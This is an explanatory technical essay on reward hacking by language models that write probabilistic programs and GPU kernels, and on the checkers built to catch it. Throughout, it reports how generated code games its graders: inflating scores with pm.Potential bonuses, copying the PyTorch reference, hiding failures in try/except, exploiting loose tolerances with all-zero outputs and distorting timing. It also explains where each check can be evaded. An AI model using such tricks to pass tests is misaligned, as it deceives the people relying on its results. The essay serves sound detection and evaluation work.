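The most obvious limit is computing time. Enumerating every data set of d binary points takes 2^d estimates, which is 8 for three points but 1,048,576 for twenty. At one second per estimate, checking a single program with twenty points would take about 12 days. Checking a random selection of the data sets would be faster, but it can miss excess mass that a program concentrates on a few of them.

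The computation required also encourages checking only a sample of programs. If 1% of programs hack, a sample of eight contains no hacks 92% of the time. Five such samples, about as many as a run of 29 steps allows, contain no hacks two times in three. Finding at least one hack with 95% probability would take 299 programs. Three flips have only eight possible outcomes, and the reward already supplies the estimate for one of them, so the researchers could have checked every program with seven more estimates each.

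The tolerance lets small bonuses through. One generated program added log(1 + exp(−d·n)), which is 0.0486 when d·n = 3, just under the threshold of 0.05. An LLM judge reading the code caught it. A bonus this small can still matter in training, because GRPO measures each reward against the spread within its group. If the programs without a bonus have almost identical scores, an extra 0.05 nats can put a program at the top.

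Each check also covers only one setting of the inputs, while the definition requires M = 1 for all settings. A program that ends with `score(x)` has M = e^x, so it passes a test at x = 0. The coin experiment always used three flips, so a program that adds a bonus only for four or more flips would pass every time.

Tests that need less computation miss more exploits. One such test draws the program's random quantities once and measures how much `pm.Potential` adds to the log-probability at that point. Karwowski and colleagues found two kinds of exploit that this pointwise test does not detect, in programs with rewards of 10.43 and 9.83 nats. One of these exploits added log(a/b), where a and b are probabilities from two independent parts of the model.

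Testing a single draw can mislead. Suppose all the `observe` statements are proper and the bonus t depends only on the random draws. Then M is the average of e^t over those draws. If t = log(a/b), M is the average of a/b. The bonus is zero wherever a = b, but small values of b make the average large. If a is uniform and b is the logistic function of a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, M is 0.5 × 8.4 = 4.2, more than four times too large. A test at one typical point would not detect this error.

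### Checks for a badly specified model

Statisticians have separate numerical checks for models whose probabilities sum to one but that fit the data badly. *Calibration, Not Compilation* measures how well these checks work on probabilistic programs.

A posterior predictive check fits the model to the real data, generates many artificial data sets from the fitted model, and compares them with the real one. If the real counts have mean 3 and variance 12, a Poisson model fitted to them generates data with a variance of about 3, so almost none of the artificial data sets are as spread out as the real one. The paper compares the mean, standard deviation, maximum and number of zeros, and flags a program if any real value is in the top or bottom 1% of the artificial values.

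Simulation-based calibration tests whether the inference is consistent with the model. It draws a parameter value from the prior (the distribution the program assumes before seeing data), generates data from that value, fits the model to the data, and ranks the original value among the fitted draws. Over many repetitions, every rank should be equally common.

The benchmark has 200 faulty programs, all of which run, each paired with a correct version.

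| Check | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation-based calibration alone | 5% | 5% |
| Posterior predictive checks alone | 56% | 0% |
| Predictive checks and sampler diagnostics | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus comparison with a small library of standard models | 78% | 2% |
| The same, plus comparison with the known correct program | 88% | 2% |

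Sampler diagnostics are warnings that the inference engine has not explored the model properly. The last row is an upper bound because it relies on the correct program, which nobody has in ordinary use.

Simulation-based calibration did no better than chance here, flagging faulty and correct programs equally often, because it never uses the real data. It tests a Poisson model, for example, on data generated from a Poisson model, and the two are consistent.

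Predictive checks and simulation-based calibration mostly detect different faults from the test of M. Adding `score(log 2)` doubles every weight but leaves the fitted distribution unchanged, so neither check detects it. Some other hacks do change the fit. For example, observing the same data twice makes the model overconfident, so the ranks in simulation-based calibration pile up at the extremes. A program that ignores its data is harder to detect, because its fitted distribution is the prior and the ranks of its parameters look fine. For this case, *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) recommends also ranking the joint likelihood of the data, which revealed the fault in all of its simulations.

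Calibration checks also miss some errors. *Calibration, Not Compilation* notes that a wrong model can pass if its predictions are wide enough to cover the data, and that the check cannot distinguish two models with the same predictions but different causal structures. Its 2% false rejection rate is also a lower bound. The benchmark leaves out mixture models and Bayesian neural networks because the sampler fails on them even when the program is correct.

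The diagnostics are useful for generating programs as well as filtering them. *RefineStat* (2025) uses them to decide when a small language model should rewrite its choice of prior or likelihood, and it produced better programs than a method that only enforced correct syntax. In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, seven capable models tried to repair 98 misspecified programs they had written. They succeeded in 84% of cases with calibration feedback, 71% with a review by another language model, and 46% with no feedback. These pooled figures exclude GPT-4o-mini as too weak to use feedback; it repaired 18% of its programs with the diagnostics and 41% without them.

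## Applying the rule to real languages, and what it wrongly rejects

The numerical check left 22 of 108 suspicious programs undecided. The typing rules decide every program, but the proof behind them covers only a small idealised language that isn't used for statistics. To apply the restrictions to real languages, Karwowski and colleagues built two checkers, SafePyMC for PyMC and SafeStan for Stan.

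### SafePyMC

A PyMC program is Python code that builds a model object for the inference engine to use. SafePyMC inspects the finished object before inference starts. It rejects the program if the object contains a `pm.Potential` term or a custom density, or if its observations are not attached to the data the evaluator supplied.

No version of this check can be fully secure, because Python code can alter its own objects as it runs, and the untrusted code has to run before there is an object to inspect. The three rules also cover only part of the safe language. The earlier program that used the coin flips to compute their own probabilities has a total mass of 8, but none of the rules excludes it, because it has no `pm.Potential`, uses an ordinary coin-flip distribution and attaches it to the supplied data. SafePyMC is therefore closer to a pattern ban than to a conservative rule.

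In a test, SafePyMC rejected all 20 exploits and accepted the one honest program, a standard coin model. Karwowski and colleagues picked the exploits from the highest-scoring programs, which mostly relied on `pm.Potential`, so the test favoured a checker that bans it. The single honest program provides almost no evidence about how often SafePyMC rejects honest programs, because a checker that refused half of them would still have a 50% chance of accepting this one.

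The researchers also tested SafePyMC for false acceptance on 37,339 valid programs from their training runs, and it rejected all 116 that had a positive reward. The two large runs contained 1,410 programs with `pm.Potential`, of which at most 106 had a positive reward. SafePyMC also has to reject the other 1,300 or so. Some of these are hacks, like the one that added log(d + 1) and still scored below zero, but others may be honest, and the paper does not report how many there are of each.

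### SafeStan

SafeStan is a modified Stan compiler that checks the source text, so the program never runs before the verdict. Someone trusted first names the protected variables, meaning the data that the model has to predict. In Stan, `y ~ normal(0, 1)` acts as an `observe` if y is data and sets a prior if y is an unknown parameter. The compiler's README, *SafeStan (SStan) for stanc3* by jkarwowski, gives these main rules:

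| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| No `target +=`, `target()` or functions ending in `_lp` | Adding arbitrary terms to the score |
| Each protected variable appears exactly once on the left of `~`, whole, before any other use | Ignoring data, counting it twice or using it to predict itself |
| Only built-in distributions after `~` | Custom densities with the wrong total |
| Each parameter has exactly one `~` statement, before any other use | Missing or double-counted priors |
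| No such statements inside loops, and the same ones in both branches of an `if` | Repeating or skipping an observation |

The rule about parameters has no counterpart in the idealised language, where a program draws every unknown with `sample`, which always gives it a proper distribution. A Stan program only declares its parameters. If a parameter between 0 and 2 has no `~` statement, Stan gives it a density of 1 over the whole range, so the total mass is 2.

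Real languages also have more ways to change the score than the idealised language, which has a single `score` instruction to remove. The later paper's list of banned Stan constructs adds `jacobian +=`, `reject()` and `fatal_error()` to the README's. The older modelling languages BUGS and JAGS have no instruction for changing the score directly, but their users get the same effect by observing an invented data point. For example, observing the constant 0 from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.001 adds 6 nats to the score. SafeStan blocks this by allowing only protected data and parameters on the left of `~`.

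Even an accepted program would have the wrong total mass if the software computing its score dropped constant terms, as Stan does by default for `~` statements. Stan drops them because they make no difference to the fitted parameters, but without its constant, a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 has an area of 2.5 instead of 1. Karwowski and colleagues had to turn this default off in their regression experiment.

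### The gated training runs

The published paper's abstract says that SafeStan "suppresses" likelihood hacking under optimisation pressure. The evidence comes from short training runs on the coin task, in which a gate could penalise a program by lowering its reward.

The first gate followed SafeStan's rules, but the full compiler check was off in this run. The generator wrote PyMC, so software translated each program into Stan, and then a text filter and a lightweight version of the checker examined it. Programs that failed translation skipped the gate and kept their reward, so training could favor programs that don't translate. In this run, however, every program that executed also translated.

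A second run used the language model GPT-5.2 as a judge. It read each program and labelled it honest, likelihood hacking or evaluator hacking. Only verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.8 led to a penalty.

| | SafeStan-aligned gate | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 12 | 12 |
| Programs generated | 4,800 | 9,600 |
| Programs that ran | 4,550 | 9,203 |
| Programs flagged | 8 | 5 |
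| Programs penalised | 8 | 3 |

The SafeStan-aligned gate penalised eight programs. The text filter wrongly rejected five of them, which mentioned `pm.Potential` only in a comment that has no effect on what the program does. The checker itself penalised the other three. One added terms to the score, one branched on the data, and one did both. The judge flagged five programs, all as likelihood hacking, but two kept their reward because its confidence was too low.

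These counts don't show what the gates missed, so Karwowski and colleagues checked for that with the eight-way check of M. It flagged 1.1% of the programs sampled from ungated runs and none of the 638 sampled from the three gated runs (420 from runs with the judge and 218 from runs with the SafeStan-aligned gate).

If the gates had no effect and 1.1% of programs were still hacks, a sample of 218 would contain no hacks about 8% of the time. For the judge's sample of 420, the chance is 0.8%. So the audit provides reasonable evidence that the judge's runs had less hacking, but only weak evidence for SafeStan's rules. Finding no hacks in 218 programs is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.4%, which is above the rate without a gate. The gated runs were also less than half as long as the two large ungated ones, so hacking had less time to spread.

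The number of penalties also makes it unclear whether the gate had any effect. About 4% of valid programs in the large ungated runs contained `pm.Potential`. At that rate, the first step of the SafeStan-aligned run would have produced about 15 penalties, yet the whole run produced eight. The gate can't have pushed the rate down from 4%, because the rate in that run was never that high. Perhaps `pm.Potential` starts out rare and spreads only when nothing penalises it, in which case the gate worked. The runs may also have differed in some other way. A longer comparison from the same starting point, with the full compiler check on, would settle the question.

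### How many published models fit

To measure what SafeStan excludes, Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 different Stan models from textbooks, conference talks, case studies and public collections. They asked a language model to translate each one into SafeStan. It left 315 unchanged, made minor mechanical changes to 406, and labelled the other 442 as needing a major change. Counting the first two groups as compatible gives 721 models, or 62%.

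The share of compatible models depends heavily on their source. Case studies by the statistician Michael Betancourt make up a quarter of the sample, and 88% of the models in them were compatible. Without them, the overall share falls to 53%.

The 442 incompatible models divide as follows, by the main reason that the language model gave:

| Obstacle | Models |
|---|---|
| Flat or improper priors | 164 |
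| Mixtures written by hand | 40 |
| Other likelihoods written by hand | 109 |
| Custom priors or processes | 43 |
| Data that the program uses in a forbidden way | 50 |
| Other | 36 |

The checker is right to refuse the largest group of rejected models. They use a flat prior over an infinite range, which has no finite total, so they don't have M = 1. They are still useful to statisticians because the fitted parameters can be sensible.

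Karwowski and colleagues suggest replacing flat priors with very wide proper ones and adding a built-in mixture operator, which the idealised language already has. They project that these changes would make another 204 models compatible, for a total of 925, or 79.5%. If log Z is the reward, the widths of the new priors would have to be chosen with care. Making an already wide prior ten times wider barely changes the fitted parameters, but it divides Z by about ten, which lowers log Z by about 2.3 nats for each parameter.

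The remaining 238 models include many standard tools of applied statistics, such as hidden Markov models, topic models, survival models with incomplete records, and models that estimate animal populations from repeated captures. Stan has no discrete parameters, so programmers sum over the hidden states by hand and add the result with `target +=`. The sum is often a proper probability, but SafeStan rejects the program because it forbids that instruction. Its developers could add a trusted operator for each kind of model, but each one would enlarge the trusted base.

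The researchers ran the compatible translations and confirmed that their results matched the originals, but they describe no similar check for the major label. A language model can fail to find a translation that exists, so some of the 442 cases labeled major may fit after all.

The rule can also wrongly accept a program. SafeStan forbids a program to read protected data before observing it, but one worked example in the translation instructions gets around this by adding a second, unprotected copy of y to the inputs. This is harmless when a trusted person converts an existing model, but in training it would open the loophole that the theorem leaves for inputs containing a copy of y. The 406 minor translations may include others that rely on such copies, and the totals do not count them separately.

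### Rejected programs and inexpressible models

The 62% figure describes which models people can express in SafeStan. As a filter on programs exactly as their authors wrote them, SafeStan would accept only 315 of the 1,163, or 27%. The difference comes from rewrites such as this one:

```
for (n in 1:N) y[n] ~ normal(beta * x[n], 1);   // rejected
y ~ normal(beta * x, 1);                        // accepted
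```

Both lines define the same model. SafeStan rejects the first because the observation is inside a loop and refers to one element of y at a time. This does little harm, since a generator can learn the second form from a few rejections.

Other rejections are harder to avoid. Suppose each day's temperature depends on the day before:

```
for (t in 2:T) y[t] ~ normal(phi * y[t-1], 1);
```

The idealised language allows this, because each temperature is a separate datum that a program may use freely after observing it. SafeStan treats the whole series as one datum, so a program can't use yesterday's value until it has observed every day at once. This model can be rewritten as a single Gaussian distribution over the whole series. But a financial model in which the size of each day's swings depends on earlier swings generally has no equivalent among the built-in distributions, so it can't be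 rewritten in a form SafeStan accepts.

The number of valid programs the rule rejects therefore depends on the task. On a task involving three coin flips, where a few lines are enough, the SafeStan-aligned gate penalised fewer than two programs in a thousand. A generator writing models of animal populations or financial time series would run into the restrictions far more often.

### Enforcing rules during generation

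A filter can waste a lot of generated text because it rejects a whole program for one bad line. Constrained decoding applies the rules while the model is writing. A language model produces text in tokens, which are short pieces of words or code, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The decoder removes the tokens that would break a rule and samples from the rest. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) notes that constrained decoding generally requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

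The checker also has to judge unfinished programs. Some of SafeStan's rules would suit this well. A decoder can block `target +=` as soon as the model starts to write it, and can block a second observation of y. To make sure y is observed at all, the decoder would have to prevent the program from ending until it includes an observation of y.

*RefineStat* checks whole statements instead of single tokens. After the model writes a statement, the checker tests whether it parses, whether the distribution exists in PyMC, and whether its parameters have valid names, types and values. It also checks that the program has defined every variable it uses. If a test fails, the system resamples only the offending part. A typical repair changes `sd=sigma`, which current versions of PyMC no longer accept, to `sigma=sigma`.

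With four open language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, 45–50% of the resulting programs ran and produced samples, compared with 10–11% without constraints and 21% with a tool that enforced only the grammar. Checking the programs' parameters contributed most, and removing that check lowered the rate from 50% to 35.5%. The programs that still failed often had correct code but defined a statistical model that the sampler couldn't handle.

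The full system used 1.9 times as many tokens as unconstrained generation, ranging from 0.6 to 2.5 times across five data sets. Most of these tokens come from the later loop that rewrites the prior or likelihood when diagnostics fail. Without the loop, constrained generation used 113 to 294 tokens per program, compared with 607 to 884 for the unconstrained model, and 16–49% more than grammar-guided generation. These counts exclude the computing time needed to run the sampler for the diagnostics.

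*RefineStat* does not try to prevent likelihood hacking. One of its published example programs predicts a count C from a formula that multiplies C itself by an unknown factor a. For a fixed a, the total mass for one count is 1/|1 − a|, and averaging this over the possible values of a gives infinity. The program still passes RefineStat's checks because all its distributions and parameter names are valid. SafeStan's rule against using data before observing it would reject the program.

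Constraints can also make the output worse. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) compared code generated with and without constraints in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. The constraints came from the most advanced type checker available for this purpose, which doesn't support user-defined types, imports or calls to functions that appear later in the file. Six models wrote solutions to standard programming problems, and the solutions were scored with unit tests. Unconstrained generation did significantly better in 22 of the 24 configurations. The best model, Qwen-2.5-32B, solved 82.3% of one set of problems without constraints and 72.3% with them.

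The constrained programs seldom broke the type rules, but too many were never completed. If the checker blocks a call to a function that would be defined later in the program, the model has to continue with text to which it assigns low probability. It can then repeat itself until it reaches the time or token limit. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* had already traced most of its remaining compiler errors to such repetition.

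In a separate experiment with syntax rules, Biagiola and colleagues varied how much of the language the checker accepted. A complete checker increased the share of correct programs by amounts ranging from 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. Incomplete checkers reduced it by up to 97%. False rejections therefore do more harm during generation than afterwards, because a model can start again after a filter rejects its program, while a decoder can leave it stuck halfway through one.

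Only 27% of published Stan models pass SafeStan unchanged, so a language model trained on public Stan code would often begin a program in a form that SafeStan forbids. This could be a problem for anyone who wants to enforce SafeStan token by token. Training the generator on accepted programs first should help. When Biagiola and colleagues did this for TypeScript, runs that hit the time limit fell by 53–73% and runs that hit the token limit fell by 74–94%. In some cases, constrained generation matched unconstrained generation.

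## Running the output: test suites and GPU kernels

SafeStan's rules can work because every honest statistical model has the same property, M = 1. Most programs share no such property. A sorting routine has to sort and a payroll program has to pay the right amounts, and no list of permitted constructs ensures either. Testers therefore usually run ordinary code on some inputs and compare the outputs with a reference, which can be a list of known answers or a slower program they trust.

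GPU kernels are a useful test case because developers have applied both text bans and execution tests to them. A GPU kernel is a small program for a graphics processor that performs one step of a neural network's arithmetic, such as multiplying two matrices. It is unrelated to the operating-system kernel that runs eBPF programs. In KernelBench, the standard benchmark, a language model receives a working program written with the machine-learning library PyTorch and must write a faster replacement. The benchmark runs both programs on five random inputs of one fixed size and accepts the replacement if the outputs are close enough.

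### What a passed test proves

A program that gives a wrong answer with probability p on an input drawn from the test distribution passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it passes them all, a tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p for which this probability is below 5%. These are the values of p above 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large. Passing 300 tests therefore rules out failure rates above 1%, but passing KernelBench's five tests rules out only failure rates above 45%.

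The bound holds only for inputs like the tested ones. Softmax, a common step in neural networks, takes the exponential of each number in a list and divides by the total. In 32-bit arithmetic the exponential overflows for inputs above about 88, so well-written programs first subtract the largest number from each, as in the log-sum-exp formula. A kernel that skips the subtraction will pass any number of tests with inputs from a standard Gaussian, which practically never exceed 10, but will fail on a list that contains a 100.

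A special case can also be too rare for random tests to find. A program that fails on one of the 4.3 billion possible 32-bit integers passes a million random tests 99.98% of the time. Only a proof that the program matches its reference covers every input.

Testing at a fixed input size is especially weak for kernels. A kernel typically splits its data into blocks of, say, 1,024 elements and needs extra code for an incomplete last block. If the benchmark's input size is a multiple of 1,024, it never tests that code. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes a test that varies the sizes and compares the outputs with a 64-bit reference. The test caught all nine kernels with planted bugs and accepted all 15 correct ones, though the sample is too small to reliably estimate error rates in practice.

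Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, ran a much larger audit. They tested 2,638 kernels that another system's pipeline had already accepted, using new sizes, extreme values and repeated runs. They found at least one violation in 62.1% of the kernels. The standard check accepted 1,487 kernels that their verifier rejected, and rejected only 14 that their verifier accepted.

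Some of their tests need no tolerance. One feeds in values such as infinity and "not a number" (NaN) and requires them to appear in the output wherever the reference produces them. Overall, 39.5% of the kernels failed at least one test without a tolerance, but only 8.7% did when the test with infinities and NaNs was excluded. A kernel that turns NaN into an ordinary number is not a faithful replacement and can hide an error during training, although a user whose data never contain such values would see no difference.

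A kernel that passes good tests in isolation can still make a larger system less accurate. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains 31 tasks built from real changes to AI frameworks such as vLLM, which serves language models. Five models produced kernels that passed all unit tests in 43% of attempts. When the researchers put those kernels into the frameworks, the surrounding neural network kept its accuracy in only 47.65% of cases.

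### How close is close enough

Two correct kernels can give different answers because floating-point arithmetic rounds. In 16-bit floating point, the representable numbers just above 2,048 are two apart, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice gives 2,048, while adding the two ones first gives 2,050. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on how the programmer divided the work. A test that required identical outputs would reject many correct kernels, so testers allow a tolerance.

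KernelBench accepts a kernel's output k against the reference output r if every element satisfies

|r − k| ≤ t + t·|k|

with t = 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and t = 0.01 for 16-bit ones. If k is zero, the condition becomes |r| ≤ t, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes whenever the right answers are small. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that this works on 4 of 60 basic problems at the 16-bit tolerance. One is a softmax over 393,216 numbers, where the average output is about 0.0000025.

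Two generated kernels in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments had passed this way. One applied softmax to chunks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so its rows summed to 384 instead of 1. The researchers treated it as their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output, and they became suspicious because its measured speedup of 283 times was physically impossible. A text scan for forbidden library calls had cleared both kernels, since neither made any. The researchers recommend dividing the error by the size of the reference output, checking how much of the output the kernel wrote, and testing known properties such as softmax rows summing to 1, any one of which would have caught both kernels.

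A tighter tolerance catches more bugs but rejects more correct kernels. Shah and Shrestha cite an experiment that set a separate tolerance for each operation, based on the errors of correct kernels. The detection rate rose from 73.2% to 82.4% across 2,467 faulty cases, but false rejections rose from 0 to 20 across 1,882 correct ones.

Researchers disagree about how to choose the tolerance. Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, argues that it should follow from the number format, the operation's sensitivity to rounding and the accuracy that users need. Copying the measured error of one implementation would be circular, because any less accurate implementation would then automatically fail. Shah and Shrestha take a similar approach. For a sum of N terms, they allow an error of about 4ε√N times the scale of the values, where ε is the rounding error of the number format. This method needs no collection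 of correct kernels, so it works for operations the tester has never seen.

The test software is also part of the trusted base. KernelBench originally ran the reference just before the generated kernel, and the kernel's output could be assigned the same memory, which still held the right answers. A kernel that computed only part of the output could then pass. The team that trained Kevin, a model that writes kernels, found this bug and fixed it by running the generated kernel first.

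### Kevin's text bans

Even a perfect comparison of outputs would pass a generator that has not written a kernel. The reference is a working PyTorch program, so the easiest way to match its outputs is to call PyTorch.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (*Kevin*, 2025) met this problem when they used reinforcement learning to train a model to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. A correct kernel earned 0.3 plus its speedup over PyTorch, so a copy of the reference earned 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3. They responded by setting the reward to zero for any program that contained certain words.

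| Banned text | What the ban was meant to stop | Honest code it can also hit |
|---|---|---|
| `torch.nn`, `torch.nn.functional` | Copying the PyTorch reference | Standard PyTorch code for defining the model and storing its weights |
| `try`, `except` | Wrapping a broken kernel so that PyTorch takes over when it fails | Ordinary error handling |
| `pass` | Defining an empty class that inherits the reference's method | Empty blocks, and comments about a "forward pass" |

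The first ban can't have worked exactly as the paper describes. The task requires a PyTorch model, which programmers normally define with `torch.nn.Module`, and the prompt allows `torch.nn` for parameters, containers and initialisation. The kernel the paper highlights uses both `torch.nn.Module` and `torch.nn.Parameter`. A literal search for `torch.nn` would have given it a reward of zero, so the real filter must have made exceptions.

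The ban on `pass` has a similar problem if the filter searches raw text. One of the paper's example tasks contains the comment "Forward pass of the model", and a legitimate kernel that keeps this comment would get no credit. The same kind of error occurred in the coin experiment, where the gate rejected programs for mentioning `pm.Potential` in a comment.

All three rules ban patterns, and a program can get around them. Python's `x @ w` multiplies two PyTorch matrices without the text `torch.nn`, and an empty class can contain a comment string instead of `pass`. On tasks with several operations, the model also used a subtler workaround, writing its own code for simple steps and leaving the compute-heavy convolution to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues then gave zero reward to any program that used a PyTorch functional operator.

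They don't report how many legitimate kernels the bans rejected. The bans on `try` and `pass` probably reject few of them, because a kernel rarely needs either and a generator in training can learn to leave them out. A ban on library functions is harder to get right, because many tasks legitimately use the library for minor steps.

*CUDA Agent* (2026) describes test software that blocks calls to `torch.nn.functional` while the program runs, so comments and class definitions don't trigger the block. File permissions also stop the agent from editing the test scripts. The block still depends on a list of names, and a program can reach the same library routines in other ways.

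### KernelAudit's three requirements

A better check would determine what a library call contributes to the result and whether the task permits it. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song et al., 2026) built such a check and used it to audit six existing kernel checkers, which it calls validators. A kernel must produce correct outputs and do the core work itself, and the measured time must cover all of that work.

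**Correct outputs.** The audit runs each kernel on up to 16 tests, including repeated calls. It sets the tolerance by running the reference twice, in its normal precision and in 64-bit precision, with the same weights and inputs. The difference between the two runs shows how much rounding error the reference itself makes. The audit takes the 99th percentile of this difference, in both absolute and relative terms, and multiplies each by four. With a for the absolute allowance and ρ for the relative one, a 32-bit kernel passes if every element satisfies

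|k − r| ≤ a + ρ·|r|

The allowances have minimum values of 10⁻⁸ for a and 10⁻⁵ for ρ. A softmax that returns all zeros when the true values are around 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ would be off by about 250 times the minimum absolute allowance, so it would fail as long as the reference's own rounding error is small.

The absolute allowance also prevents false rejections. One tanh kernel had a relative error of 34% at its worst point, but only because the true value there was almost zero. Its largest absolute error was 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, within the allowance of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so it passed. Another kernel gave the right answer on the first call and badly wrong ones on the second and third, which a test that called the kernel only once would have missed.

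Li and colleagues base the tolerance on the measured error of the reference rather than that of the kernel under test, which avoids the worst of Veit's circularity. An inaccurate reference would still produce a loose tolerance, so the audit does not judge the outputs if the relative tolerance would exceed 0.001.

To check that a kernel uses its own implementation, the audit records which PyTorch library operations run and selects those that do a substantial share of the work. It then repeats the run with the same inputs but replaces the results of the selected operations with random noise of similar size. If the final output changes by more than 0.1%, the output depends on the library, and the kernel fails if the task forbids that use.

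In one case, a custom convolution failed to compile and the program silently used PyTorch's version instead. Three of the six validators accepted the program. Replacing PyTorch's result with noise changed the output by a factor of millions, which exposed the substitution.

Whether a library call counts as cheating depends on the task's rules. If the task is to write an addition kernel, calling the library's addition routine defeats the purpose. If the task is matrix multiplication and the rules allow the library to add a constant at the end, the same call is fine, and a text ban on the routine would wrongly reject the kernel. The audit therefore uses words in the source code only to decide where to look, and never fails a kernel because of them.

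A program can also bypass PyTorch and call NVIDIA's libraries directly. To detect this, the audit compares the routines that run on the processor with a list of 23,666 known library routines. It correctly classified a kernel with an NVIDIA-like name as self-written.

**Timing checks.** A kernel can produce correct outputs and still make its measured speed misleading. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes kernels that a model wrote during training to distort the timing. Some ran their work in a second queue that the timer did not measure. Others returned an object that postponed the calculation until something read the result, and others stored old results for reuse. KernelAudit compares timings with and without extra waiting, and checks whether the program has replaced the timing functions. It found no timing violations in the 716 candidates. This is weak evidence that there were none, because the audit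 also missed a planted kernel that hid work in a second queue.

### When the audit cannot decide

A candidate gets an overall "fail" if it fails any of the three requirements and a "pass" if it passes all three. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive", as it was for 147 of the 716 candidates (20.5%). The most common cause was a reference too imprecise to set a tolerance. Other causes were timeouts, missing code, and redesigned kernels whose weights the audit could not match to the reference.

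An inconclusive verdict is weak evidence about a candidate's quality. Human reviewers examined 19 candidates with inconclusive verdicts. They found defects in eight, found none in another eight, and could not decide on the remaining three.

### What the six validators accepted

Among the 569 decided candidates, 397 failed the audit and 172 passed. The table compares these verdicts with those of the validators.

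| Validator | Check on library use | Accepted kernels that failed the audit | Audited-good kernels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA-Agent | Blocks named functions at run time | 56.4% | 8.7% |
| KernelBench | None | 65.8% | 9.9% |
| KernelGYM | None | 66.9% | 5.2% |
| robust-kbench | None | 63.7% | 12.2% |
| DeepReinforce | None | 62.6% | 6.4% |
| MusaCoder | Scans the source text | 51.7% | 8.1% |

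Only MusaCoder relied on source text. Li and colleagues reconstructed MusaCoder and DeepReinforce from published descriptions, so the originals may perform differently.

The sample includes 60 kernels that the researchers built to call NVIDIA's libraries, and these make the text scan look better than it is. Of the 56 that failed the audit, MusaCoder accepted one and CUDA-Agent accepted 55. Without these kernels and a small handwritten set, the share of accepted kernels that failed the audit ranges from 49.7% to 63.8%, and CUDA-Agent has the lowest rate.

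Both kinds of ban worked better on some collections of kernels than on others. In the collection from CUDA-L1, 148 kernels failed the audit. CUDA-Agent accepted 23 of them and MusaCoder 39, while the other four validators accepted 75 to 136. In a collection from Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, CUDA-Agent and MusaCoder accepted 97 and 98 of the 120 failing kernels, no better than validators with no such check, possibly because both bans target high-level PyTorch functions and a kernel's lower-level code can call the library without them.

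Among the four validators that don't check library use, the two with tighter tolerances rejected more of the audited-good kernels. KernelGYM and DeepReinforce, which allow a tolerance of 0.01, rejected 5.2% and 6.4%. KernelBench, at 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers, rejected 9.9%, and robust-kbench, at 0.00001, rejected 12.2%. In the two main collections, 9–10% of the kernels accepted by the looser pair had wrong outputs, compared with about 4% for the stricter pair. The validators differ in other ways too, so tolerance may not explain the whole gap.

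Wrong outputs are therefore a small part of the headline rates. Most failures came from library use forbidden by a rule that Li and colleagues added. The original prompts for the main collections had not banned library calls altogether. In one disputed case, NVIDIA's library did 99.6% of the work. The audit failed the kernel, but human reviewers considered it clean because its description disclosed that it left the matrix multiplications unchanged.

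Reviewers who allowed such declared uses estimated that 44–52% of the accepted kernels in the main collections were bad, compared with 56–71% by the audit's standard. In a sample from all seven collections, the audit rejected an estimated 96% of the kernels reviewers called defective but passed only 63% of those they called clean. By the reviewers' standard, the audit therefore makes far more false rejections than the validators make by the audit's standard. Part of the disagreement is about what the tasks should allow, which testing cannot settle.

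A way to detect library use that takes fewer resources is to measure the share of running time spent in the kernel's own code. Li and colleagues tried this on the reviewed sample, flagging kernels with a share below 50%. This caught 33 of the 34 kernels with undeclared library use but also flagged 48 of the 80 without it. The audit caught 29, wrongly flagged 14, and left 14 undecided. Much of a short kernel's measured time can go to overhead, so a low share does not prove that another library did the work.

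### Fewer bad kernels, fewer kernels

Li and colleagues then asked what would happen if each checker chose kernels for use, across 232 tasks with five candidates each. For each validator, they delivered the first candidate it accepted. For the audit, they delivered the accepted candidate with the largest measured speedup, or the first accepted one if none had a usable timing. No accepted candidate had a usable timing in 47 of the audit's 62 deliveries. If a checker accepted no candidates, the task got no kernel.

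| Checker | Tasks with a kernel | Delivered kernels that reviewers called unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | 62 (26.7%) | 1.6–3.2% |
| CUDA-Agent | 93 (40.1%) | 15.1% |
| MusaCoder | 167 (72.0%) | 29.9% |
| KernelGYM | 210 (90.5%) | 34.8% |

An "unsafe" kernel breaks one of the three requirements. The audit's figure is a range because reviewers found one unsafe kernel and had not examined another. The other three validators delivered kernels for 171 to 183 tasks, and 30–41% of those kernels were unsafe.

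KernelGYM delivered about 137 kernels that reviewers did not call unsafe, more than twice as many as the audit, but it also delivered 73 unsafe ones. The better choice depends on how much harm a bad kernel would do. A programmer who will test each kernel further may prefer KernelGYM's list, while someone who puts kernels straight into a product would do better with the audit's.

The audit's coverage is low mostly because evidence is missing. Of the 1,160 candidates, 789 were inconclusive and 187 failed. The researchers reused saved results, many from an older version of the audit, so a complete new run might cover more tasks. It would also take longer than ordinary testing. In one part of the experiment, the median gap between saved results was about seven and a half minutes for the audit and 77 seconds for the validators, though this is only an indirect measure of running time.

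### Held-out tests, file monitoring and language-model judges

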